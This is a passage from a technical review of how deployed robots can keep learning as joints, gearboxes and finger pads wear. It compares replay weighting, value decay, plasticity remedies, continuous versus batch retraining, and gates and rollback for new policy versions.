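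Despite its name, the method infers health from motion, not from temperature or current sensors. Rapid motor adaptation also relies on motion, but this method's estimates have a clear meaning for each joint, so an engineer could use them to see which joint to inspect.

The researchers compared three policies. One trained on healthy robots, another practised with weakened joints but received no health estimates, and the third practised with weakened joints and received the estimates.

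| Simulated task with weakened joints | Trained on healthy joints | Practised with weak joints | Also received health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged robot on flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Stacking a cube | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Opening a cabinet drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Picking up household objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

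Training with weak joints helped a little on most tasks and slightly hurt performance on one. The policy with health estimates did better on every task. This supports the criticism of domain randomization, because a policy trained under many conditions that it can't tell apart has to compromise between them.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the policy needs a separate health value for each joint. The second policy lacked both the estimates and the ten-step history they were based on. A policy with the same history, or with the unlabelled z from rapid motor adaptation, might have done as well. The closest test replaced the separate values with a single value for the whole robot. The policy then reached 82.3% of the full method's performance, compared with 74.6% when it received no health information.

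The simulated damage also differs from ordinary wear. Even the mildest fault removed 30% of a joint's strength, and the others removed 50%, 70% or all of it. The health values usually stayed fixed during an episode, and the tests weakened joints in the same way as the training did. The researchers leave real robots and faults that change over time to future work. Even in these favourable conditions, the health-aware policy failed to beat the ordinary one in about 18% of the combinations of weak joints tested on the arm.

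### Wear that motor readings miss

TeAR and HealthNet both deal with motors that respond too weakly, but much of the wear described earlier happens elsewhere. The table gives a rough idea of where each change would show up, based on how the hardware works rather than on measurements.

| Change | Temperature, current and voltage | Recent joint motion | Camera or task results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot motor | Yes | Often | As a loss of speed or accuracy |
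| Low voltage | Yes | Often | As a loss of speed |
| Stiffer gearbox | Possibly, as higher current | Yes, but similar to a cold gearbox | As small position errors |
| Backlash | Rarely | Yes, with a sensor on the joint's side of the gears | As small position errors |
| Worn finger pads | No | Briefly, when an object slips | As more dropped objects |
| Slipped camera | No | No | As a shifted view of a fixed marker |

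A frozen policy could still respond to worn pads if it had the right input, such as a simple count of the grasps since someone last changed the pads. In the two-grasp example from the third section, grasp A relies on the pads and becomes worse than grasp B after 3,750 attempts. An engineer who had worn out one set of pads in tests could have the robot switch to B at that point. If the next set wore 20% faster, the robot would switch 625 attempts late and lose about nine successful grasps, compared with 281 for the learning robot that averaged all its past results.

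*Machines that know they are aging* proposes a more general version, in which models of how batteries, sensors and processors age supply a health score for each. The paper acknowledges that the accuracy of such models varies with operating conditions. It warns that a machine may keep attempting tasks its hardware can no longer perform, or become cautious too early and waste capacity it still has.

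A grasp counter can cause the second mistake. If a technician fits new pads but forgets to reset the counter, the robot keeps using grasp B even though A is better again.

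## What should a robot that keeps learning remember and forget?

A robot that keeps learning stores what it has learned in the records in its replay buffer and the parameters of its neural networks, and both can become outdated. When finger pads wear, records collected with fresh pads become inaccurate and impair learning. Once a technician fits new pads, however, those records describe the robot better than anything collected the day before the replacement. Records collected before a gearbox wore loose become accurate again only if someone replaces the gearbox. Deleting old experience is therefore appropriate for some kinds of drift but harmful for others.

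### Favouring recent records

A simple compromise is to keep old records but sample them less often. *GB-DQN* (2025), a version of Q-learning that combines several networks, reduces a record's priority exponentially with age. In a basic version of this idea, each record has the weight

w = e^(−age/m),

where m sets the length of the memory.

In the third section's example, the robot has a buffer of 100,000 grasps when its pads tear in one afternoon, and it should switch from a light grip to a firm one. With equal weights, the robot takes 25,000 grasps to switch and drops about 6,250 objects that the firm grip would have held. With m = 10,000, it switches after about 2,900 grasps, or two days at one grasp a minute, because new grasps then make up a quarter of the total weight. It drops only about 720 such objects in that time.

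Many replay methods instead favour records with a large temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the current value estimate and the one calculated using the record. On a fixed task, the robot tends to learn most from these records. After wear, a record can also have a large error because it no longer describes the robot. *GB-DQN* combines error and age, so a record with a large error counts for less if it is old.

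*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that smooth weighting keeps more variety than a smaller buffer with the same average age of data. It keeps as much variety as a plain buffer about a third larger, because every record still has some chance of selection. The paper also finds that ordinary replay can update recent records just as often if the algorithm does more updates. That works on a fixed task, but on a worn robot the extra updates would also repeat the outdated records.

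Weighting records by age fails when old conditions return. Suppose someone replaces the pads every 10,000 grasps and has just done so. With m = 10,000, a record made 500 grasps ago with worn pads has a weight of 0.95, while one made 10,000 grasps ago with fresh pads has a weight of only 0.37, even though it matches the current pads better.

One alternative is to measure how much the environment has changed and use that to prioritize past experiences for replay. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* does this with a method called DEER, which estimates how strongly a change affects the transitions between states. On four simulated tasks, DEER performed 11.54% better than the best existing replay methods. When conditions shifted by 200%, the improvement was 22.53%.

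### Letting old values fade

Changing the sampling doesn't remove outdated values from the network. As its engine weakened, the simulated car in the third section could no longer reach certain states, and its value estimates for those states became far too high. Störck and colleagues designed Space-sampled Value Decay for such cases. They adapted the idea from models of rodent choice, in which the value of any option the animal doesn't take gradually fades.

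Alongside normal learning, the algorithm picks random states s′, whether or not the robot has visited them recently, and pulls the values of all actions there towards a baseline b:

Q(s′, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s′, a) + ηb.

The forgetting rate η lies between 0 and 1. New experience counteracts the pull toward b in states the robot visits often, but the values approach b in states it no longer visits. For a neural network, a term added to the training objective has the same effect.

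They also prove a bound on the error for an action that has had no normal update for τ steps, if the decay applies to it at every step:

error ≤ [1 − (1 − η)^τ] D + (1 − η)^τ (|ε| + Δτ).

D is the distance between the baseline and the true value, ε is the error at the last normal update, and Δ is the most that any true value can change in one step. The first term is the error from replacing knowledge with a guess, and the second is the error from keeping outdated knowledge. Forgetting everything gives the lowest bound if |ε| + Δτ is larger than D, and forgetting nothing does if it is smaller.

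Suppose the estimate was correct at the last update, the true value changes by at most 0.00004 per attempt, and the baseline is within 0.2 of the true value. Keeping the old estimate then gives the better bound for the first 5,000 attempts, and using the baseline gives the better bound after that. An engineer rarely knows these numbers, so the researchers use a rate between the extremes. The bound is also little help with repairs, because one large jump makes Δ large for the whole calculation.

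The choice of baseline matters as much as the rate. In the two-grasp example, new pads raise grasp A's success rate to 0.90, but the robot's estimate for A is still 0.50, so it keeps using grasp B, which has a success rate of 0.75. With a baseline of 1 and η = 0.0015 per attempt, the estimate for A rises past 0.75 after about 460 attempts, so the robot tries A again and discovers the improvement. With a baseline of 0, the estimate falls and the robot never returns to A.

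While the pads are still worn, the optimistic baseline makes the robot use the worse grasp too often. With a learning rate of 0.01, a robot whose grasp A actually succeeds only half the time would still use A in about 15% of its attempts, losing nearly 40 successful grasps per thousand attempts. Forgetting at a tenth of that rate would reduce the loss to about four, but the robot would then take some 4,600 attempts to try A again after a repair, by which time B would again be the better grasp.

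### Six drifting tasks

Störck and colleagues added value decay to two off-policy algorithms, DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), and tested them on six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. The table shows the average reward per episode over all of training. Rewards are comparable only within a row. "Stopped early" means the ordinary algorithm stopped learning after 10% to 25% of the run.

| Task | What changed | Stopped early | Ordinary algorithm | With value decay | PPO |
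|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Motor force fell | 48.7 | 98.9 | 394.3 | 475.5 |
| Drive up a hill | Engine power fell | −200.0 | −187.3 | −177.3 | −147.8 |
| Balance a pendulum | Cart mass fell | 390.2 | 945.0 | 984.1 | 860.1 |
| Land a spacecraft, on/off thrusters | Target pad switched | −110.9 | −280.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Land a spacecraft, variable thrusters | Target pad switched | −37.0 | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
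| Pick up one of two boxes | Target box switched | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on its base algorithm in all six tasks. With on/off thrusters, the base algorithm did worse than the version that had stopped learning, so continued learning can do harm if nothing removes outdated information. PPO, which keeps no old data, did better than value decay in four tasks. But with variable thrusters the difference between the two was negligible, and a method that keeps the network's parameters near their starting values scored higher than both. Value decay had the best average rank, but its lead was not statistically significant.

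Only some of these gains come from coping with drift. When the researchers repeated the tests without drift, value decay still helped in every task except the one with the boxes, where it made no difference. So some of its benefit may come from better exploration or more stable value estimates. The researchers also chose the forgetting rate and baseline for each task by trying a few values, and those trials would take much longer on a robot.

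The researchers say the method's main practical limitation is that it needs a way to generate realistic states. For a robot arm, software can pick random joint angles within the known limits, but picking random pixels won't produce a realistic image of a bin. In the box task, the researchers could generate all 2,016 possible arrangements.

### Why keeping all the data does not prevent forgetting

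The box and spacecraft tasks switch back and forth between two targets, so a robot that forgets the old target has to learn it again. Neural networks often forget without being designed to, because updates for a new condition change parameters that the network needed for an old one. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A common remedy is to keep all old records in the replay buffer and continue training on them.

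Zhou, Bohez and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting and Imbalance in Robot Lifelong Learning with Off-policy Data*, found that keeping every record doesn't always prevent forgetting. Using an algorithm called MPO and keeping all the data, they trained a simulated two-legged robot with 20 joints to walk. After 200,000 training steps, they changed its body or the ground and trained it for another million. The changes included a right hip bent by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), larger feet and softer ground. The policy's performance on the original robot dropped sharply soon after the change.

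The explanation is similar to the one for the car with the weakening engine. The value function overestimates some actions that are rare in the old records. After the change, the robot can no longer correct these errors by trying the actions with its original body.

A more conservative algorithm avoids actions that the records don't support. Zhou and colleagues used one called critic regularized regression, which trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving each the weight

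e^(A/β).

Here A is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it seems than what the policy would normally do. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average one. With β = 0.1, it counts about 22,000 times as much, so a single overestimated action can dominate. A high β preserved the old skill, but the robot explored too little and so learned less well on its changed body.

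Their solution, the *offline distillation pipeline*, separates the two jobs. While the robot is working, MPO learns freely and may forget. Afterwards, the conservative algorithm trains a new policy from scratch on all the stored data, without moving the robot. This policy did better across the original and altered robots than any of the algorithms used alone. The pipeline also worked in tests with three successive conditions.

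Distillation had a problem of its own. With a less conservative setting, a policy trained on all the data sometimes walked much worse on the original robot than one trained only on the original robot's data. The altered robot had produced five times as many records, and these also had higher rewards because training on it started from a policy that could already walk. Two experiments helped to identify the cause:

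- Halving the rewards in the altered robot's records restored performance on both bodies, which suggests that the high rewards had inflated the values for the original robot.
- Training a separate policy network for each body, with a shared value function, also worked. This suggests that a single network fitted the smaller dataset poorly.

Both fixes require knowing which body each record came from. Raising β to 1 largely solved the problem without that knowledge, though performance dropped slightly on the altered robot. Balancing the amount of data was less reliable. Even with equal shares, the less conservative version did not consistently reach the reward of over 400 that was possible with the original robot's data alone.

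All of these experiments took place in simulation, with three random seeds. The policy also received the true physical parameters of its current body as inputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what a robot without this information could do.

They also count every past condition as equally important. That makes sense for finger pads, which will be fresh again after the next replacement. But if nobody plans to replace the gearbox, the robot has little reason to preserve its ability to work with the gearbox as it was two years ago.

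### Predicting the robot's next condition

Old records do less harm if the algorithm knows what condition the robot was in when it made them. A grasp from January can then improve the value estimates for fresh pads without changing those for worn ones. The method by Xie and colleagues, called LILAC, learns such labels itself, using the hidden variable z from the first section:

1. After each episode, one network summarizes what happened as a value of z.
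2. Another network has to predict the episode's next states and rewards from the states, the actions and z. It can do this well only if z captures what has changed.
3. A network with a memory learns how z changes from one episode to the next.
4. Before a new episode, this network predicts the next z, and the policy uses the prediction throughout the episode.

Rapid motor adaptation, described in the previous section, estimates the current condition from the last half second of motion. LILAC forecasts the condition before the robot moves, and it keeps learning.

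Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on four simulated tasks, with three random seeds each. In one, an arm reached for an invisible target that moved around a circle between episodes. In the others, a running robot faced changing winds and target speeds, a four-legged robot carried changing loads, and an agent collected food in an open world with changing disturbances. LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three other algorithms on all four tasks. Ordinary soft actor-critic, which mixed all its records in one buffer, learned an average behaviour that suited no particular condition.

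LILAC's reward hardly depended on how fast the target moved. The target took about 31 episodes to go round the circle at 0.2 radians per episode, and about eight at 0.8. A method that only tracks recent data would usually do worse with the faster target. LILAC could instead learn the pattern and reuse what it had learned about each position.

This success depends on the pattern repeating. The target kept passing through the same region, but a gearbox that keeps loosening creates conditions the policy wasn't trained on. LILAC might predict the next value of z correctly without having learned how to act under those conditions. It also can't predict when a gear tooth will break, and because its prediction is fixed for each episode, it would be wrong if the tooth broke halfway through.

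### Keeping a separate policy for each condition

When a robot alternates between a few distinct conditions, engineers can give each one its own policy. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach in a computer network rather than a robot. A program sends requests to ten servers and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. The best waiting time depends on the current workload.

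The software's detector identifies the workload from a few measurements. When a workload is new, the system explores once and trains a policy for it, then reuses that policy whenever the workload returns. A safety monitor switches to a simple default policy when delays become too long.

In their example, a single policy that learned continuously had to relearn a workload when that workload returned. Separate policies avoided this and worked well even when the detector made some mistakes. A single policy with a replay buffer also reduced forgetting, but less reliably than separate policies did.

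Chin and colleagues review similar methods for controlling machines, including some that create a new model whenever no existing one fits. They point out that these methods assume distinct conditions, so they are poorly suited to soft materials, which age continuously. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (2022) uses a statistical model to group experience into tasks when nobody tells the robot which task it is facing. It also uses domain randomization to give each task's networks a robust starting point.

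Gradual wear has no natural boundaries between conditions. As grasp A's pads wear out, the grasp's success rate falls from 0.90 to 0.50. An engineer could divide the pads' life into four stages and train a separate policy for each. The success rate would change by 0.10 within each stage, but each policy would have only a quarter of the data. With four stages each for the pads, the gearbox and the camera's position, the robot would need up to 64 policies. Separate policies therefore make more sense for swapping between two gripper types than for following several parts as they wear.

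### Networks that become harder to train

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, even if all its data are current, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which the network learns the new task but loses the old one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that deep networks trained with standard methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network. They found the effect in both image classification and reinforcement learning.

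*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on flying robots, describes an example similar to wear. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the friction of the ground kept changing. With standard PPO, it adjusted its gait well at first but became less able to adapt over long training.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, review the suspected causes. Some artificial neurons stop responding to any input, parameters grow large, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) carries over settings from earlier tasks. The usual remedies address these causes:

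- *Resets* give some or all of the network new random parameters. The algorithm can keep the replay buffer, so the network relearns from stored data.
- *Regularization* penalizes large parameters, or parameters far from their starting values.
- *Layer normalization* rescales the signals inside the network to keep them in a useful range.
- *Continual backpropagation* replaces a few of the least useful neurons at a time and protects the new ones until they have had time to learn.

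Resetting the network leaves outdated records in the replay buffer, so a reset alone does not remedy wear. In Störck and colleagues' six tasks, periodic full resets that kept the buffer clearly improved the reward in three, made no difference in one and lowered it in two. Regularizing the network towards its starting parameters helped in four tasks and hurt in two.

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested layer normalization and continual backpropagation on simulated robots that used *streaming* learning. In this method, the algorithm updates the network after every step and then discards the experience, so skills from earlier training survive only in the network's parameters.

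A four-legged robot first learned to walk to a goal. It continued for 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, then kept learning for another 1.5 million steps after one sudden change. The table gives the highest success rate during those 1.5 million steps, followed by the average. The plain streaming version already uses an optimizer that limits the size of each update.

| Method | Three joints of one leg stuck | Goals moved sideways | Slippery floor |
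|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, learning in batches | 41%, 11% | 6%, 1% | 0.4%, 0% |
| Streaming | 97%, 75% | 66%, 18% | 37%, 10% |
| Streaming with continual backpropagation | 92%, 70% | 60%, 25% | 34%, 15% |
| Streaming with layer normalization | 86%, 54% | 85%, 44% | 68%, 28% |

Limiting the updates mattered a great deal. With Adam, a standard optimizer without such a limit, the streaming robot's average peak never exceeded 19%. Layer normalization helped with the moved goals and the slippery floor but not with the damaged leg. The version with layer normalization also started from a different pretrained network, so the comparison isn't exact. Continual backpropagation raised the average in two cases but never raised the peak.

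The peaks overstate how well a deployed robot would work, because each is the best of about 150 evaluations. On a task where a robot arm pushed a cube to a moved goal, the best version peaked at 78% but averaged 23%, because performance declined again as learning continued. A humanoid with impaired joints moved a box successfully at most 25% of the time, up from 8% before adapting. The slippery floor is hard to relate to a real one, since the paper lists its friction coefficient as −1.8 and real coefficients can't be negative.

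These experiments show that a pretrained network can still adapt. But each run included only one change, and the robot was never returned to its original condition, so they don't show whether the network would still adapt after a year of changes or how much it had forgotten.

Gradual wear may be easier on a network than such sudden changes. Liu and Mou trained networks to attach random labels to images and repeatedly replaced the labels. With abrupt replacement, one network's accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 rounds. When they moved from one set of labels to the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They argue that after a small change, the best parameters are still close to the old ones, so ordinary training can reach them.

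Liu and Mou studied image and text tasks, not robots. In reinforcement learning, the training targets also change as the policy improves, so the network may face abrupt changes even when the robot wears slowly. Liu and Mou suggest making abrupt changes more gradual by training on a mixture of old and new data and slowly increasing the share of new data. For a robot with a newly bent finger, this would protect the network but keep it training longer on data that no longer applies.

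Results on physical robots are scarcer. The Physical Atari agents regained some reward after moving to another robot, but that experiment lasted hours. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the amount of randomness in a PPO policy's actions affects plasticity, and deployed a policy on a real seven-joint arm. The deployment shows that the policy works on hardware, but it does not show whether its network could keep learning there for months.

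### Matching the method to the drift

The table matches the methods to the three kinds of drift. These matches are based on how the methods work and on the simulated results above, not on a comparison of the methods on worn robots.

| Drift | Example | What to keep | Methods that fit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, in one direction | A gearbox that loosens | Mostly recent records | Replay weighted by age; value decay | The memory is too long for the rate of wear, or too short to average out chance |
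| Sudden and new | A bent finger | General skills in the network, few records of the affected movements | Streaming updates of limited size; value decay with an optimistic baseline | Large updates destroy skills that still work |
| Cyclic | Pads that wear and get replaced | Records from the whole cycle, labelled by condition | Hidden-variable models; offline distillation; separate policies if the conditions are distinct | The robot misidentifies its condition |

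A single robot usually needs more than one of these, because its pads go through cycles while its gearbox ages in one direction. One way to combine them would be to weight each record by how closely the robot's condition at the time matches its condition now. If the software logs the number of grasps since the last pad change and since the last gearbox change, the weight could be

w = e^(−(difference in pad age)/2,000 − (difference in gearbox age)/100,000).

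Just after a pad change, a record from 10,000 grasps ago, when the previous pads were new, would have a weight of 0.90. A record from 500 grasps ago, made with badly worn pads, would have a weight of less than 0.01. Weighting by age alone gave them 0.37 and 0.95. The two constants are invented, and an engineer would have to estimate the real values from how quickly each part's wear changes grasp results.

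## Should a deployed robot learn continuously or be retrained in batches?

A robot that learns continuously changes its policy as it works, perhaps after every attempt. With batch retraining, the robot collects experience under a fixed policy, and engineers then train, test and install a new one. The waste-sorting robots received a new policy this way every week. Both approaches can use the same records and much the same algorithms, but they differ in how often the policy changes and whether anyone checks the new version before it controls the robot.

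### The case for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue for continuous learning in their 2026 position paper. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", engineers freeze a policy at deployment and eventually retrain it after its performance falls. Behdin and colleagues think this only postpones the problem.

They take their definition from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, who call a problem continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. To make this exact, Abel and colleagues start from a set of fixed behaviours called a basis, for example every policy that a particular neural network can represent. A learning agent switches between members of the basis as its experience grows. It has stopped learning if, from some moment on, it acts like one member for ever, and the definition then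 says that the agent "reaches" the basis. Given an environment e, a performance measure v, a set of available agents Λ and a basis Λ_B, the problem is continual if

no λ* in argmax v(λ, e) over λ in Λ ever reaches Λ_B.

Abel and colleagues give the example of an environment with ten tasks and a 0.1% chance of switching between them at each step, without any signal to the agent. Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero. They call this result unsurprising, and it matches the two-grasp example in the third section.

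Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. Suppose a gripper's pads repeatedly wear out and get replaced, and the basis contains only "always grip lightly" and "always grip firmly". The best agent has to keep switching between them, so the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "grip lightly for the first few thousand grasps after a pad change, then firmly", and that rule is the best one available, an agent can settle on it and stop learning, even though the pads wear as before. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but reply that computing power and memory restrict which bases are realistic. For a robot, this means we can't tell from the definition alone whether the network's parameters have to change after deployment.

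Behdin and colleagues therefore also rely on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the real world is far more complex than any agent can represent. On this view, no fixed policy within the agent's reach is the best one, so it can always gain by adapting. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) requires test environments in which an optimal agent of limited capacity never stops learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the limit applies to an agent of any size, because the agent is part of the world it has to predict.

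The hypothesis is more convincing for a household robot than for an arm that lifts the same part all day. Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy is enough for some small problems, such as checkers, which a program already plays perfectly. They don't include the arm among these, because its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. But an arm with a few wearing parts is a small world compared with a household, and a frozen policy with the right inputs might handle most of the wear.

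They list four reasons why a deployed agent's world keeps changing. The robot examples here are added:

- *The agent's own actions* change what happens next, as when a firm grip wears out the pads.
- *The dynamics* change for outside reasons, such as aging hardware or the seasons.
- *Goals* change, as when a warehouse manager starts to value gentle handling over speed.
- *New situations* appear that training never covered, such as an unfamiliar package.

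Their thesis has one condition, *measurable deployment*, which means that a trustworthy reward signal must remain available after deployment. They concede that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal. Their thesis therefore doesn't apply to a gripper whose worn pads make it miscount its successes, as in the second section, until someone fixes the counting.

### A code editor, a taxi service and a rusty hinge

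Both production successes in the position paper are software services. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions and release new versions throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system assigns drivers to passengers and updates its value estimates as results arrive. It increased revenue by more than $30 million a year.

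Cursor Tab is arguably a case of very fast batch retraining, since a frozen model serves users until the next one replaces it. It also gathers data much faster than any robot. Detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 75% between two policies takes about 2,180 attempts. Cursor Tab receives that many requests in half a second, while a single arm making one attempt a minute needs 36 hours. A bad code suggestion also does little harm and doesn't damage hardware.

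In robotics, Behdin and colleagues base their argument on the gap between simulation and reality. Policies trained in simulation often fail on physical robots because friction, delays and camera images differ, and because real robots wear. This is a good reason to let a robot learn after it leaves the simulator, but a weaker reason to let it learn indefinitely. Most of those differences are present on the first day, and once the robot has adjusted to them, it needs further learning only for what changes later.

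Their one experiment with wear is a simulated toy problem called the Rusting Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction in the hinge grows. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. The later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning on an ordinary pendulum. On the rusting one, the copies got worse because they had never learned the larger torques that a stiff hinge requires, while the agent that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs.

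The test shows that a frozen policy fails when friction leaves the range it was trained on. But the copies had neither of the two main remedies from the seventh section: a memory from which to infer the friction, and advance practice with stiffer hinges. The learner also received an exact reward, and its mistakes could not damage the motor.

### The case for batches

The serious alternative to continuous learning is to update the policy only at chosen times and only after a test. Nobody in this debate defends permanently freezing the policy of a robot that wears.

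The main advantage of retraining in batches is that someone can examine the policy before it acts. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, treat each update as a software release. They point out that it is harder than an ordinary release because a retrained skill comes with no list of changes, engineers can check it only statistically, and a fault may not appear until the robot is back at work. If a policy changes after every attempt, a test of 1,090 attempts covers 1,090 slightly different policies. The test measures how well the learning process has worked so far, but not how safe the next version is.

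Exploration can also cause damage, because trying a different grip can break the object or the finger. Batch retraining lets engineers choose when and how the robot explores, for example by using a spare arm or cheap objects. The robot still has to explore, though, because a frozen policy that never varies its actions produces records with little to learn from.

Batches also give people time to catch a faulty reward. In the second section's example, mislabelled attempts teach a continuously learning robot to use the worse grip. An engineer who checks a few hundred labels by hand before each retraining could find the fault before the robot learns from it. The pause between batches also lets engineers test whether the network has lost old skills while learning new ones.

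Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies aren't safe either, since they degrade until a person intervenes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner misbehaves. Their point about degradation holds for policies that nobody updates, but it largely doesn't apply to monthly retraining with a proper test. They accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. They still object that people usually make that decision, and may make it late.

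Agia argues that a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, however much data its policy has learned from, and that the failure may be irreversible. He therefore develops safeguards that operate outside the policy, such as monitors that detect a failing attempt. A robot would need these whether it learns continuously or runs a frozen policy.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the workplace safety agency EU-OSHA. A European Parliament summary lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that an outside body must assess. A learned system that stops an arm when a person comes near could fall under this rule, but a policy that only picks grasps probably would not. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it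 is unclear whether the rule covers only systems that keep learning after deployment.

### How often should engineers retrain?

An invented example shows how the retraining schedule depends on drift and the losses from each retraining. A group of robots makes 10,000 attempts a week, and its success rate falls by half a percentage point a week. The lost work, testing and labour for each retraining are equivalent to losing 400 successes, or about eight hours of output at an 80% success rate. We assume for now that retraining restores full performance.

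One week after a retraining, the robots lose successes at a rate of 50 a week, after two weeks at a rate of 100, and so on. Over an interval of T weeks the average is 25T, and the retraining adds 400/T. The total weekly loss is

L(T) = 25T + 400/T.

Setting the derivative, 25 − 400/T², to zero gives T = 4.

| Weeks between retrainings | Lost to drift, per week | Cost of retraining, per week | Total |
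|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 16 | 400 | 25 | 425 |

The minimum is flat, so an engineer who guesses the interval wrong by a factor of two loses only another 50 successes a week. In general, the best interval is

T = √(2C / nd),

where C is the cost of one retraining, n the number of attempts a week and d the weekly fall in the success rate. If the robots wear four times as fast, they need retraining twice as often.

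The assumption that retraining restores full performance is optimistic, because some of the loss from worn pads remains whichever grip the policy chooses. If retraining recovers only half of the decline, the best retraining interval grows to about 5.7 weeks. The other half accumulates until someone changes the pads.

Continuous learning amounts to making C very small. If each update lost only 4 successes, the best interval would be under three days and the total loss would be 20 successes a week instead of 200. Faster computers and more efficient algorithms can reduce the training part of C. The testing part is harder to reduce, because a test that can detect a five-point drop would use more than half of the 4,000 attempts the robots make in that interval. These attempts still do useful work, so the test loses few successes if the new policy is good. If it is bad, half of the test attempts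 run on the worse policy.

For sudden drift, an alarm works better than a fixed retraining schedule. Suppose success stays at 80% for months and then drops to 75% in one afternoon. A four-week schedule leaves the fault in place for two weeks on average, which loses 1,000 successes, and every retraining before the fault is wasted. With the strictest threshold in the sixth section's table, the CUSUM test detects this drop after about 690 attempts, or 12 hours, by which time 35 successes have been lost. It also raises a false alarm about every six weeks, so an engineer should inspect the robot before retraining it. Even after a real alarm, retraining can't begin until the robots have collected attempts in their new condition. A robot with both gradual and sudden drift needs a schedule and an alarm.

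### Gates, staged releases and rollback

Retraining can also make a policy worse, and the formula leaves this out. Qin and colleagues tested two safeguards on a simulated task for two robot arms. They trained a policy for 13 rounds and secretly damaged three of the new versions by adding noise to the network's parameters. They did this with four random seeds, for 12 damaged versions in all.

One safeguard was a *gate*, which ran the old and new versions for 30 episodes each and released the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, which was almost certain in advance because the researchers had chosen noise that lowered reward by well over 10%. Its rejection of 22.5% of the undamaged versions is more informative. Some of these may have been worse than the old version, since ordinary training sometimes goes wrong. The rejection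 rate for undamaged versions ranged from 0% with two seeds to 50% with another.

The other safeguard, *rollback*, released every version and restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions, with no false alarms. The three it missed were all in the same run, where reward fell by only 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. Without either safeguard, a damaged version reduced reward by 14.5% on average, and further training usually repaired the damage within about one round.

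Most wear would not trigger this kind of rollback. A 5% loss from worn fingers is well inside the limit, and when performance falls slowly, the median falls with it. Qin and colleagues also warn that rollback restores only the parameters, while the policy's performance depends on surroundings that may have drifted since. For example, a policy saved in March and reinstalled in June would be suited to the finger pads as they were in March.

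If the gate in the retraining example rejects 22.5% of good versions at random, the old policy sometimes has to stay in service for another interval. The best retraining interval then shortens to about 3.2 weeks, and the weekly loss rises from 200 to about 250. If the gate catches every bad version, and a bad version would otherwise perform five points worse than a good one until the next retraining, the gate reduces the overall loss once more than about one version in five is bad.

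A safeguard can also fail by blocking too much. Qin and colleagues built a filter that blocked dangerous movements, and it removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five of six tasks. They then found that it cancelled at least three quarters of all movements, because someone had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace. The violation count alone would not have revealed this mistake. No task succeeded with the filter on, though most of the test policies could hardly do the tasks without it.

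Similar safeguards are appearing in software for physical robots. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for a Franka Panda arm that saves the current version before each upgrade, then runs the new one for a trial period before confirming it. *RoboLineage* (2026) compares each candidate with the policy it came from and recommends whether to deploy it, hold it, roll back or collect more data, but a person has to confirm the decision. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) points out that rolling back a physical machine requires checking it again in the state the new version left it in, whereas a web server can send requests back to the old version at once.

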